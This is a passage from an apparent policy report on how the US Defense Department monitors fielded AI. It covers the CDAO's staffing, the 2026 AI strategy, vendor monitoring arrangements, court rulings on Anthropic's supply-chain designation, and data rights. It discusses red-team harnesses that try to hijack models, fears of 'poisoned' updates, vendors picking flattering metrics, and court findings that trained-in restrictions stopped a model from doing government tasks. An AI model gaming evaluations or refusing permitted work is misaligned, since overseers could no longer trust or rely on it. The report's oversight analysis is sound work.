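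The office then worked for more than two years without a charter. Hicks had set a deadline of June 1, 2022, but the charter was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a staff shortage in the office that handled such documents. Officials from the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer's organization told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role. The inspector general concluded in November 2024 that DoD had not made the CDAO's responsibilities clear to the rest of the department.

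DoD issued the charter four days after the inspector general's report. Maher (2024) noted in *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy* that an accompanying instruction was still to come. The charter addressed much of the criticism about roles but left responsibility for monitoring vague. The inspector general had evaluated only strategy and policy, so the report offers no evidence about whether components were monitoring their systems.

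On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the authority of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority".

DoD disagreed. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's use of AI. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office would keep its statutory duties and that the move would not add layers of review.

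Moving the CDAO under USD(R&E) has an advantage for monitoring because that official also oversees developmental testing, and so can now direct both the people who write AI policy and those who advise programs on testing. But the CDAO has lost its direct access to the deputy secretary, which would have helped in a dispute with a military service over data or an unsafe model.

### Staffing and the working council

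DoD authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO in 2023, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's findings by the news site Bot Mutiny. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same figure. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its move.

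The Pathway's first task had been to staff this office fully. According to CDAO officials, DoD assigned the Responsible AI Division to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. With three posts filled, the division had one staff member for every 126 reported AI uses. It was never meant to monitor all of them itself, but three people would struggle even to read a detailed performance report on each use.

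DoD also has difficulty counting its AI workers. GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. DoD planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to fully carry out the recommendation. As of September 2025, DoD had given GAO no further information.

The Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. During the gap, officials from four components ran into problems that they said collaboration would have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and that the Air Force struggled to learn about other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure.

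The council still has no charter setting out roles or how often it should meet, although the Pathway called for one in 2022. GAO warned that the council could lapse again and recommended that the CDAO issue a charter and address the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both recommendations.

As of April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete. The count doesn't measure progress on monitoring very well, because naming a Responsible AI lead counts as much as producing guidance on who monitors fielded systems. CDAO officials said that having the components name those leads was among the first tasks finished.

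These findings are good evidence of weak central support, but they don't show that a fielded model failed because of it. Some components may monitor well without the CDAO's help. However, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in GAO's survey of ten AI uses, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs.

### The January 2026 strategy

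On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered DoD to become an "AI-first" force. In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he told leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", so it's unclear whether "imperfect alignment" includes a model's failure to detect trucks.

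The memorandum directs the CDAO to measure how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" deploy AI and complete their development cycles. The projects include drone swarms, AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil. The CDAO must also rank a wider group of AI efforts "by speed and impact" and create metrics for how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions.

Decisions about which AI capabilities to fund or drop will depend mainly on the usage and mission-impact metrics. This ties measurements to consequences much more strongly than anything in the toolkit does. How much it helps monitoring depends on how the CDAO defines mission impact. Crews may keep using the drone all winter because the boxes they see are accurate, so usage could stay high while recall fell to 60%. A mission-impact metric that included the share of confirmed trucks that the drone found would reveal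 the decline and threaten the program's funding.

The strategy also directs the CDAO to arrange for vendors' latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. If a planning staff gets a new version of its chatbot every few months, checking each new version for sudden faults matters more than watching for a slow decline in one version. A new version might summarize battlefield reports more fluently but leave out casualty figures more often. To catch this, the staff would need a fixed set of reports with known contents, and someone to test each new version on them before the old one is withdrawn.

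Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" that slow experimentation and fielding, including "test and evaluation and certification". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The monitoring plan is required by DoD Manual 5000.101, not by statute, so the board could presumably waive it.

The section on Responsible AI is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and models whose usage policies may limit lawful military applications. It gives the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity and requires contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

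That section mentions neither monitoring nor the 2020 principles. It requires the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, but it doesn't cancel the principles, the Pathway or the toolkit. GAO was still measuring DoD's progress against the Pathway in October.

### The arguments over speed

DoD's case for the strategy starts with competition. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael has also argued that DoD historically deployed too little AI. On this view, a long review harms troops by leaving them without a useful tool while it continues.

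The strategy also promises to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and update quickly. This approach has merit because no test before fielding will cover every condition. A unit that flies a few drones in the first snowfall and reports back that week may expose a weakness sooner than another year of laboratory testing. But operators' feedback usually leaves out objects that nobody saw, such as trucks, so rapid updates need systematic checks as well.

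The memorandum's list of blockers covers data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies". It doesn't name "responsible AI" or ethical considerations, though Defense One (2026) read the strategy as including both. Listing testing as a blocker is the more direct concern for monitoring, because it could encourage managers to treat a request for more winter data as an obstacle.

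GAO argues that DoD must develop AI responsibly so that service members can trust it and adopt it quickly. The Pathway made much the same case in 2022, presenting Responsible AI as a way to reduce hesitation and move faster. Both sides want speed, but they disagree about whether testing and monitoring mostly delay adoption or make people willing to use the result. Neither side offers measurements that would settle this. A crew that loses confidence in the drone after one bad winter might ignore it the next summer, when it works well, but crews might also tolerate a flawed model if updates arrived quickly.

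The CDAO's charter makes it responsible for assurance policy as well as for accelerating adoption, and the strategy adds speed metrics that senior leaders see every month. An official who delays a model to investigate poor recall will make those metrics worse, while the benefit, finding trucks that crews would otherwise have missed, won't be visible unless somebody measures it.

### New requirements from the White House and Congress

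The June 2026 White House memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 also rescinded the previous memorandum on AI in national security, along with associated guidance. It called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and required DoD to update its policies to match. It also ordered standard testing methods that cover the "sustainment of high-security AI systems". DoD's part of that work goes through the director of the National Security Agency, so the CDAO may not write the next methods for checking some fielded systems.

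Congress has given the CDAO a larger role. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an archived provision of the 2026 defense authorization act, puts the CDAO in charge of a team from across DoD that must complete a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 1, 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and "time periods for validating" models, so it could set the monitoring interval that the directive, the manual and the toolkit do not specify.

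The Secretary must use the framework to assess all major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The provision doesn't expressly require repeat assessments after that, or require anyone to withdraw a system that performs badly. It also covers only systems with at least 500 DoD users a year that are tied to important information systems. A vehicle-recognition model that a few dozen drone crews use could fall outside the provision.

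## Vendors as monitors of their own models

The CDAO's three Responsible AI staff can't follow hundreds of AI uses, and many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that built them. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced awards to four of these companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to speed up its use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. These models can write text and code and carry out tasks on a computer. How much a vendor can monitor its model once it is fielded depends on who runs the model, who can change it, and who can read what users type.

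### What a vendor can and cannot see

If the planning staff's new chatbot starts leaving casualty figures out of its summaries, the vendor can run older versions on the same text to find out when the fault began. It knows what changed in the training and can train a replacement. It may already know about the problem from another customer, such as a hospital whose summaries leave out drug doses.

Having many customers helps most with rare faults. If the model drops a figure from one summary in 1,000, a staff that carefully checks 200 summaries a month has a small chance of finding an example:

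P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

A vendor whose customers check 20,000 similar summaries between them can expect about 20 examples, provided the customers report what they find.

Government versions of a model can differ from commercial ones, so lessons from one customer don't always apply to another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. Users notice a refusal immediately and can complain, but a summary with a missing figure looks complete, so a vendor that waits for complaints may never hear about the omission.

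A vendor that finds its newest version is worse than the last has reason to play this down, because it could lose a contract renewal by reporting it. It can also choose a measure that makes the model look good, such as how fluent the summaries are.

Vendors also know little about the consequences of a fault. An engineer might count a missing number as a minor error, while the planning staff knows that a commander sent too few medics because of it. On a classified network, the engineer may not be able to see the error without a security clearance and DoD's permission to read the material.

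### Three ways to divide the work

If the vendor runs the model, the staff's prompts pass through the vendor's software, which can screen each prompt and answer, record refusals and delays, and alert the vendor's engineers. The engineers can also compare a sample of summaries with the original reports, find missing figures, and release a corrected version without waiting for a complaint. Finding missing figures is easier than finding the trucks that the drone missed, because the figures are in the original report. But the engineers need permission to read both texts, and someone has to pay for the checks.

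A vendor that runs the model can also change it between checks by DoD staff. Unless the vendor notifies DoD of each change, DoD's baseline may describe a version that is no longer in use.

If the vendor instead delivers a finished model, DoD or one of its contractors tests, installs and runs it, and the government keeps the prompts and answers. A staff officer who notices a missing casualty figure tells the program office, which decides whether it can send the vendor an example. If the report is secret, someone may have to write an unclassified imitation that produces the same fault. The vendor then trains a replacement, and DoD tests it before switching. DoD always knows which version it has, and the vendor can't change that version in the middle of an operation. But repairs take longer, and the vendor learns only what the government tells it.

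Under either arrangement, a third party could test each new version of a model on a hidden set of reports, much as operational testers use reserved footage. It could also compare two companies' models on the same task, with no product of its own to protect.

A third party sees only test material, though. If a fault affects one summary in 1,000, a test on 300 reports has about a three-in-four chance of missing it. Like the operational testers, a third party needs fresh examples from the units and notice of every new version.

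### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with DoD

Anthropic and OpenAI are useful to compare because they accepted nearly opposite arrangements. Anthropic's models have been on the government's classified networks since June 2024. In March 2025 DoD began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. OpenAI reached its agreement on classified use in late February 2026.

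The details about Claude Gov come from declarations that Anthropic filed in court, which DoD did not rebut. OpenAI described its arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which includes extracts from the contract.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Anthropic delivers a model to DoD or a main contractor | Cloud only, with no models on devices in the field |
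| Safeguards | Training built into the model, contractual limits on use, and a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block them | A "safety stack" that OpenAI runs and controls |
| Cleared staff | Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance and responds to DoD's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Updates | A new model replaces the old one after DoD and cloud providers test it | OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers that check use |
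| Visibility of use | Anthropic can't see prompts or risk scores | OpenAI can verify whether DoD stays within its "red lines" |

OpenAI's arrangement is close to one in which the vendor both runs and monitors the model. But the monitoring OpenAI describes mainly covers how DoD uses the model. OpenAI's red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A classifier, which sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden, could flag a request to track Americans but fail to detect a missing casualty figure. OpenAI's cleared engineers could also look for such errors, but the published extracts don't commit them to do so or to give DoD the results.

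The contract extracts cite Directive 3000.09 for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems needs rigorous testing "before deployment". They leave out the owning component's duty to monitor the weapon afterward and don't require OpenAI to help with that monitoring. The arrangement also wouldn't suit the drone if its vehicle-recognition model had to run on board, because OpenAI bans running its models on field devices.

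Claude Gov fits the delivered-model arrangement. Before each new model went into use, evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. After deployment, Anthropic had contractual limits on the model's use but could not enforce them technically or directly see what DoD was doing. Anthropic told the court that its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that the model had no faults, since a vendor that can't see prompts depends on users to notice and report problems.

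Anthropic also told the court that a deployed model is static and can't "degrade or change" on its own. That is true of the model's internal numbers, but its performance can drift if the reports it processes change, for example if units start putting casualty figures in an attached table. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, used "drift" to mean a different risk, that Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Testing before deployment could catch a bad new version, but it can't detect a change in the reports six months later.

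### What Anthropic and DoD wanted

In fall 2025 DoD asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that the company's proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On autonomous warfare, Anthropic was partly warning DoD about performance, because it believed Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably. DoD wanted to decide for itself which lawful missions the model was fit for.

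During the negotiations, monitoring a model also became confused with controlling its use. Michael objected to an arrangement that he said Anthropic had described in December 2025, under which DoD would call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told DoD that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

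The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or doubted that Claude should do it. A vendor does part of a monitor's job when it asks whether a customer is using its model for something the model does badly. Asking whether the mission is moral raises a different issue, which DoD may reasonably not want to settle during an operation.

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused DoD's final terms, Hegseth ordered DoD to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from DoD's sensitive systems. DoD made the designation in early March under two laws, so two courts considered how much influence a vendor has over a model it has delivered.

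### Two courts on the vendor's influence

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. DoD had originally warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later focused on the risk that the company would supply a "poisoned" new version. The court answered that DoD tests each version and decides when to install it, and had offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate. It concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and violated the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

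The court also found fault with the risk assessment because Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating the contract. DoD's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to make the assessment. Michael's office also oversees developmental testing, so during the dispute one official was responsible for the contract talks, the risk assessment and much of DoD's AI testing.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation to disrupt its use. In an April order, the court had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates.

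The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the influence a vendor has before delivery. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the court found that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left DoD unsure whether Claude would work as intended. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

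The two laws define the risk differently, which helps explain how both rulings can stand. But the courts also disagreed about DoD's motive. The appeals court found that DoD had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Unless the full court rehears the case and reverses the ruling, DoD can keep excluding Anthropic under the law that the appeals court considered, despite the company's win in California.

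### Whether vendors should update fielded models

DoD argues for caution because a vendor that can repair a model can also damage it, even without sabotage. Lawfare describes the government's concern that undisclosed guardrails reflecting a company's private moral views could endanger troops and civilians. A guardrail might stay inactive through every test and then block a request that no tester had tried. DoD's testing guidebook supports part of this argument, since it acknowledges that many AI components cannot be tested comprehensively.

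Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also supported the government in the appeals case, doesn't object to a company criticizing the government or declining its business. A planning staff that depends on a model needs to know that the model will work during an operation. The staff would notice a refusal immediately, but noticing wouldn't help much if they had no other model ready.

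The opposing case is that almost any software vendor poses these risks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. DoD can test the update, delay it or refuse it. Anthropic's lawyer argued on appeal that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

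Excluding a vendor for asking questions could also make monitoring worse. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that DoD's actions would discourage discussion among the people who best understand the technology. A company that expects punishment for asking how DoD used its model has less reason to ask, and might hesitate to report a fault it found in another customer's work. Nobody has shown that a vendor has withheld such a report, but DoD would have trouble finding out if one had.

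OpenAI's agreement suggests that technical control wasn't the deciding issue for DoD. OpenAI runs safety software around a model in use and can update it, whereas Anthropic couldn't see Claude Gov's prompts. If the ability to interfere were enough to disqualify a vendor, OpenAI's arrangement would look riskier. The obvious difference is that OpenAI accepted a contract allowing "all lawful purposes", subject to the contract's stated limits. But OpenAI also kept full discretion over its safety stack and the right to terminate the contract if DoD breaks it. A classifier update that mistakenly blocked lawful requests could therefore leave a planning staff with the same problem that worried the appeals court.

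A contract could reduce the risk and still use the vendor's knowledge. It could let the vendor's cleared engineers examine faults and propose repairs, but require DoD to approve each new model and each change to the classifiers. DoD could keep the last approved version ready in case a new one failed, and have another organization test both versions. These steps would slow repairs and make it harder to meet the January 2026 strategy's 30-day goal for new models.

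Removing a vendor also creates monitoring work. In March, DoD's Chief Information Officer told components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A planning staff that replaces Claude with another model can't assume that the new model has the same error rates. It has to measure the new model on the same reports, preferably while it still has Claude for comparison.

### A testing system that doesn't depend on the vendor

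DoD began looking for such a system in March 2026, shortly after the designation. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asked companies to propose one under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DIU wanted an "evaluation harness and government-specific benchmarks" for testing any AI system against criteria the government sets, according to the solicitation, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). A harness is software that gives different models the same tasks and scores their answers. The benchmarks are the tasks and the rules for scoring them.

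Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the harness must accept AI from any contractor and produce consistent, structured results. It also has to:

- let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together
- simulate operational stress and failing networks in a way that testers can repeat
- attack models automatically, for example with prompts designed to confuse or hijack them
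- audit AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human direction, safely

The comparison between people and AI could expose faults that a test of the model alone would miss. In an invented example, officers working alone include 95% of the casualty figures in their summaries, and the model includes 97%. Officers using the model include 94%, because they stop checking the original reports and sometimes delete a figure when they shorten the text. The model would score higher than the officers working alone, but commanders would receive less complete summaries than before.

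Running the same tests on every vendor's models would also make it harder for a company to choose a measure that flatters its own. DoD could test each update before installing it, checking for missing figures and unexpected refusals. This would address part of the appeals court's concern without requiring DoD to trust the vendor's account of its model. A hidden fault could still go undetected if none of the tests triggered it.

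The system's main purpose is to assess new models as companies release them. The notice's phrase "continuously assessing new models", quoted by Defense News, means repeated testing as versions change, not constant observation of one version in the field. To catch drift as well, whoever ran the harness would need recent reports from the planning staff, with the correct figures marked, and a schedule for retesting models already in use.

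It is unclear who would run the harness. DIU and the intelligence director's office sought the proposals, but DIU usually brings in commercial technology rather than operating a permanent testing service. A contractor could run the harness for the government, although one that also sold AI models would be judging its competitors. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends that DoD lead its own testing, including benchmarking after purchase, with the CDAO as coordinator. The CDAO could compare results across components, but it would need more staff, a regular supply of examples from the units, and an agreement with program offices about what happens when a model fails, since a low score wouldn't by itself take the model out of use.

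## Who has the right to the operational data

Both DIU's planned test harness and a program office's monthly check need recent examples from the field to detect drift. DoD makes some of these records itself, such as video from its own cameras. For others it depends on a vendor, which may store the records or have written the software that produces them. DoD's data rights come from the contract and from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds DoD's own purchasing rules to the government-wide ones.

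A program office could have broad rights in the drone's logs and never receive them, because a data right doesn't oblige the vendor to deliver anything. The rules require contracting officers to specify in each contract which data and software the contractor must deliver, and when.

### The standard licenses

Since February 1, 2026, contracting officers have had to use the version of these rules in DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. For noncommercial products, DoD's rights depend mainly on who paid for development. The rules distinguish software from "technical data", which is recorded scientific or technical information such as test results.

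| License | When DoD usually gets it | What DoD may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the contractor both paid | Use it freely inside the government; share it outside for government purposes only, under nondisclosure terms. After a period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
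| Limited rights (technical data) | The contractor paid for all the development | Use it inside the government; share it outside only with permission or for a few purposes, such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights (software) | The contractor paid for all the development | Run the program on one computer at a time, back it up and modify it; let service contractors fix faults, on conditions |
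| Commercial data terms (technical data) | The data relate to a product sold to the public | Use it inside the government; share most of it outside only with permission or for a few purposes |
| Commercial software license | The vendor sells or offers the software to the public | Whatever the license allows |

These differences affect who can help with monitoring. Under government purpose rights, the program office could give the drone's technical data to a second company and ask it to find out why recall had fallen. Under limited rights, it would usually need the vendor's permission. One exception is for "covered Government support contractors", firms whose main job under their contract is to give the government independent advice on managing a program. Such a firm can't be affiliated with the vendor or its direct competitors, which rules out a company that makes a rival recognition model,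 even though it may have the most relevant expertise.

As an exception to the funding rule, DoD gets unlimited rights in test data and analyses if the contract made that testing or analysis part of the work, no matter who paid to develop the product. A program office that hired the vendor to measure recall every month could share the results with testers, the CDAO or another contractor, subject to security rules. The exception wouldn't cover measurements the vendor made on its own initiative.

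The exception is in the rules for noncommercial products, but much AI is commercial. The definition of commercial software is broad enough to include software that will go on sale to the public in time for delivery, and software that needs only minor changes to meet DoD's requirements. A model that port operators use to count trucks could qualify after small adjustments for military vehicles. No standard clause governs DoD's rights in commercial software, so those rights depend on the license.

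Small companies that develop AI under DoD's small-business research programs get extra protection for their data. According to DoD's *SBIR/STTR Regulatory Update Snapshot*, a 2025 change replaced an extendable five-year protection period with a single 20-year one. Although DoD paid for the research, it generally has only limited or restricted rights to the data during those 20 years, which may be longer than a drone using the AI stays in service.

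Vendors sometimes claim restrictions they aren't entitled to, and a contracting officer can challenge these for at least six years after delivery. The officer needs reasonable grounds to challenge a restriction, or even to ask the vendor to explain it, and needing more rights isn't enough. For commercial products, the officer must also presume that the vendor paid for all the development unless DoD has evidence that it didn't. A program office that forgot to ask for access to logs would have to negotiate for it.

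### What the 2026 rewrite changed

For years, three contract clauses mostly governed rights in technical data and software. DFARS 252.227-7013 covered noncommercial technical data, 252.227-7014 covered noncommercial software, and 252.227-7015 covered technical data for commercial products. The rewritten DFARS combines the subjects of the first two in a single clause, 252.227-7989, and 252.227-7990 appears to replace the third. This matching is based on the clauses' titles and subjects. DoD's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* warns that the marked-up copies of the old rules do not map them to the new ones. Contracts signed before February 2026 will generally still contain the old clause numbers.

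The rewritten DFARS keeps the four standard licenses. *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, a description of a webinar on the new text, presents the changes mainly as restructuring, consolidation and plainer language. The new text is a "class deviation", which replaces the codified rule until DoD withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) explains that the public can comment during the rulemaking. DoD revised other rewritten parts of the DFARS in July 2026, so the clauses on data could change again.

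The new text also leaves some questions open, including who has rights to labels that a vendor adds to government data, which could affect retraining. Suppose DoD gives the vendor 1,000 hours of winter footage, and the vendor's staff label the trucks. The instructions to contracting officers give DoD unlimited rights in "corrections or changes" to technical data that the government furnished, which might include the labels. The contract clause instead refers to "Government-furnished corrections or changes", which seems to leave out labels that the vendor adds. A program office can avoid a dispute by listing the labels as a required deliverable and stating what DoD may do with them.

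### What a fielded system records

Congress and DoD designed these categories for things like engine drawings and source code. The definitions don't mention model weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), confidence scores or usage logs. The table shows which category would probably cover each kind of record from the drone.

| Record | Who usually holds it | Do the standard clauses clearly cover it? | What monitoring needs |
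|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The unit, if DoD owns the camera and storage | They mostly don't need to, since DoD made the recording | Random samples, including footage without boxes |
| Model outputs | DoD's display or mission system, if it saves them | No | Every box, matched to a video frame and a model version |
| Confidence scores | The vendor's software | No | Scores for marked objects and for objects just below the cutoff |
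| Operator corrections | Whichever system the crew types them into | No, though DoD has a strong claim because its crew made them | The correction and the original output |
| Logs | The drone or the vendor's server | No | Times, model versions, settings and faults |
| Retrained weights | Whoever did the retraining | Probably, as software, but it can be hard to tell who paid for what | The exact version in use and the last approved one |

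Raw footage is the simplest case. DoD doesn't need a vendor's license to watch video that its own crew recorded with its own camera. If a company owned and flew the drone and sold DoD the video as a service, DoD and the company would have to settle in the contract who could keep and share it.

DoD's right to model outputs is less certain. DoD can reasonably argue that boxes drawn by software on its own drone, during its own mission, are its own records, but a license could restrict their use. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used AI to assess disaster damage in aerial images. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), FEMA officials couldn't share the model's outputs with federal and state partners because they hadn't obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. A similar gap in DoD's data rights could prevent components that use the same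 model from pooling their results.

Confidence scores can show why a model missed something. Many recognition models give each possible object a score between 0 and 1, and the software draws a box only above a cutoff, say 0.5. In the earlier example, the model found 60 of 100 vehicles in snow and drew 67 boxes. Suppose the stored scores show that 25 of the 40 missed vehicles scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and that 30 objects in that range weren't vehicles. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would raise recall from 60% to 85%. Precision would fall from about 90% to about 70%, since 85 of 122 boxes would be right. A commander might accept that trade for the rest of the winter while engineers retrained the model. If the software discards every score below 0.5, nobody can calculate the effect of a lower cutoff without running the model again.

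Operator corrections are valuable to both DoD and the vendor. When a crew member deletes a box around a tractor, DoD gets evidence of a false alarm and the vendor gets a free training example. The vendor might use thousands of these corrections to improve a product that it sells to others. DoD may accept that if it also gets the better model, but it may not want pictures of its operations used to improve a foreign customer's model. DoD and the vendor should settle this in the contract before crews start making corrections.

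The funding rule is hard to apply to retrained weights because officials must determine who paid for software at the level of the smallest practicable portion, such as one subroutine. That works when DoD pays a company to add a separate feature to an existing program. But retraining on winter images can change millions of numbers throughout the model, so there may be no separate portion that DoD paid for. If the model is noncommercial, DoD could argue that both sides paid for the new version, which would give DoD government purpose rights. Under a commercial license, DoD might pay for the retraining and still lose the improved model when its subscription ended.

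### When DoD has the right but can't use the data

The drone's software might write its log in a format that only the vendor's tools can open. A right to use the file would then do DoD little good without those tools or a document explaining the format. The vendor might also encrypt the log, because an enemy could recover it from a crashed drone. But if only the vendor has the key, DoD in practice needs the vendor's permission each time it wants to check the vendor's product.

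If a vendor stores the records on its own servers, the program office needs a way to export them and enough time to do so before the contract ends. Otherwise, the office could lose the baseline it needs to judge the next vendor's model.

Limited bandwidth can also be an obstacle, regardless of the vendor. The 50 hours of footage that analysts might search to find 100 trucks would fill about 112 gigabytes at five megabits per second. A forward unit with one megabit per second of spare bandwidth would need more than ten days to send it without interruption, so carrying a hard drive to the analysts might well be faster.

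Classification can also keep footage from people who need it, such as vendor engineers without clearances. The recall figure may be classified too, because an enemy could exploit the fact that the drone misses four trucks in ten when it snows. Data rights don't override security rules. The CDAO can use its authority to direct the release of DoD data when another component withholds records, but it must still follow those rules, and that authority doesn't give DoD a key it never had.

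### What Manual 5000.101 requires

Under the Department of Defense manual on AI testing, the program manager, in coordination with the developer, must make the relevant developer datasets, trained models and "associated data rights" available to the program's test team so that the team can evaluate the model's performance (paragraph 3.8.a).

This duty binds the manager, but the vendor has to cooperate only as far as its contract requires. A manager who has bought a model without access to its training data could therefore be violating the manual even though the vendor is meeting its contract.

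Paragraph 4.1.c is meant to prevent this by involving testers in the contract. They work with the program manager on terms for access to the developer's computing environment, its training and validation datasets, the model's structure and trained parameters, and its training methods. Access must be detailed enough for testers to evaluate the developer's own performance results. The terms also cover safety documents, software emulations and interface control documents. An emulation could let testers run the drone's software on an ordinary computer, and an interface document could help them read the data passing between the model and the display.

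The list doesn't mention logs from operational use. It isn't exhaustive, so testers can still ask for those logs. But a manager who copied the list into a contract would get good evidence about how the developer built the model and perhaps none about how it performed after it was fielded.

The manual also calls for things that DoD's buying rules discourage officials from demanding. Contracting officers may not require a commercial vendor to provide technical information about its software that it doesn't customarily give the public, except documentation of changes the government paid for. Few vendors make their training data public. The program office can offer to pay for access or choose a more open vendor, but it can't require every commercial vendor to provide such information. Requiring logs of DoD's own missions is easier to justify, because they describe what happened when DoD used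 the software and needn't reveal how the vendor built it. The rules also allow DoD to depart from a customary license that doesn't meet users' needs.

### A model bought without a clause on logs

Suppose the program office bought the drone's recognition model under the vendor's ordinary commercial license, which doesn't mention logs. The software draws boxes on the crew's screen and writes an encrypted log for the vendor's engineers. In December, crews report that the model seems to be missing trucks.

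If the control station saved a recording of the screen, the program office can still have analysts search the raw footage for trucks and count how many had boxes on the screen. That would measure recall, though slowly, but it wouldn't show which version of the model was running or whether the scores had been falling since October. If nobody saved the screen, testers would have to run the model again on the stored footage, and the license might not let them install it in a laboratory. The vendor could solve all of this by providing access to the log, but it has no obligation to do so and can charge whatever it wants.

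These terms would have avoided the problem:

- **Recording.** The software records every box, its score, the scores of objects just below the cutoff, the crew's response, the time and the model version.
- **Access.** DoD holds the encryption keys and can export the records itself, in a format that the vendor has documented.
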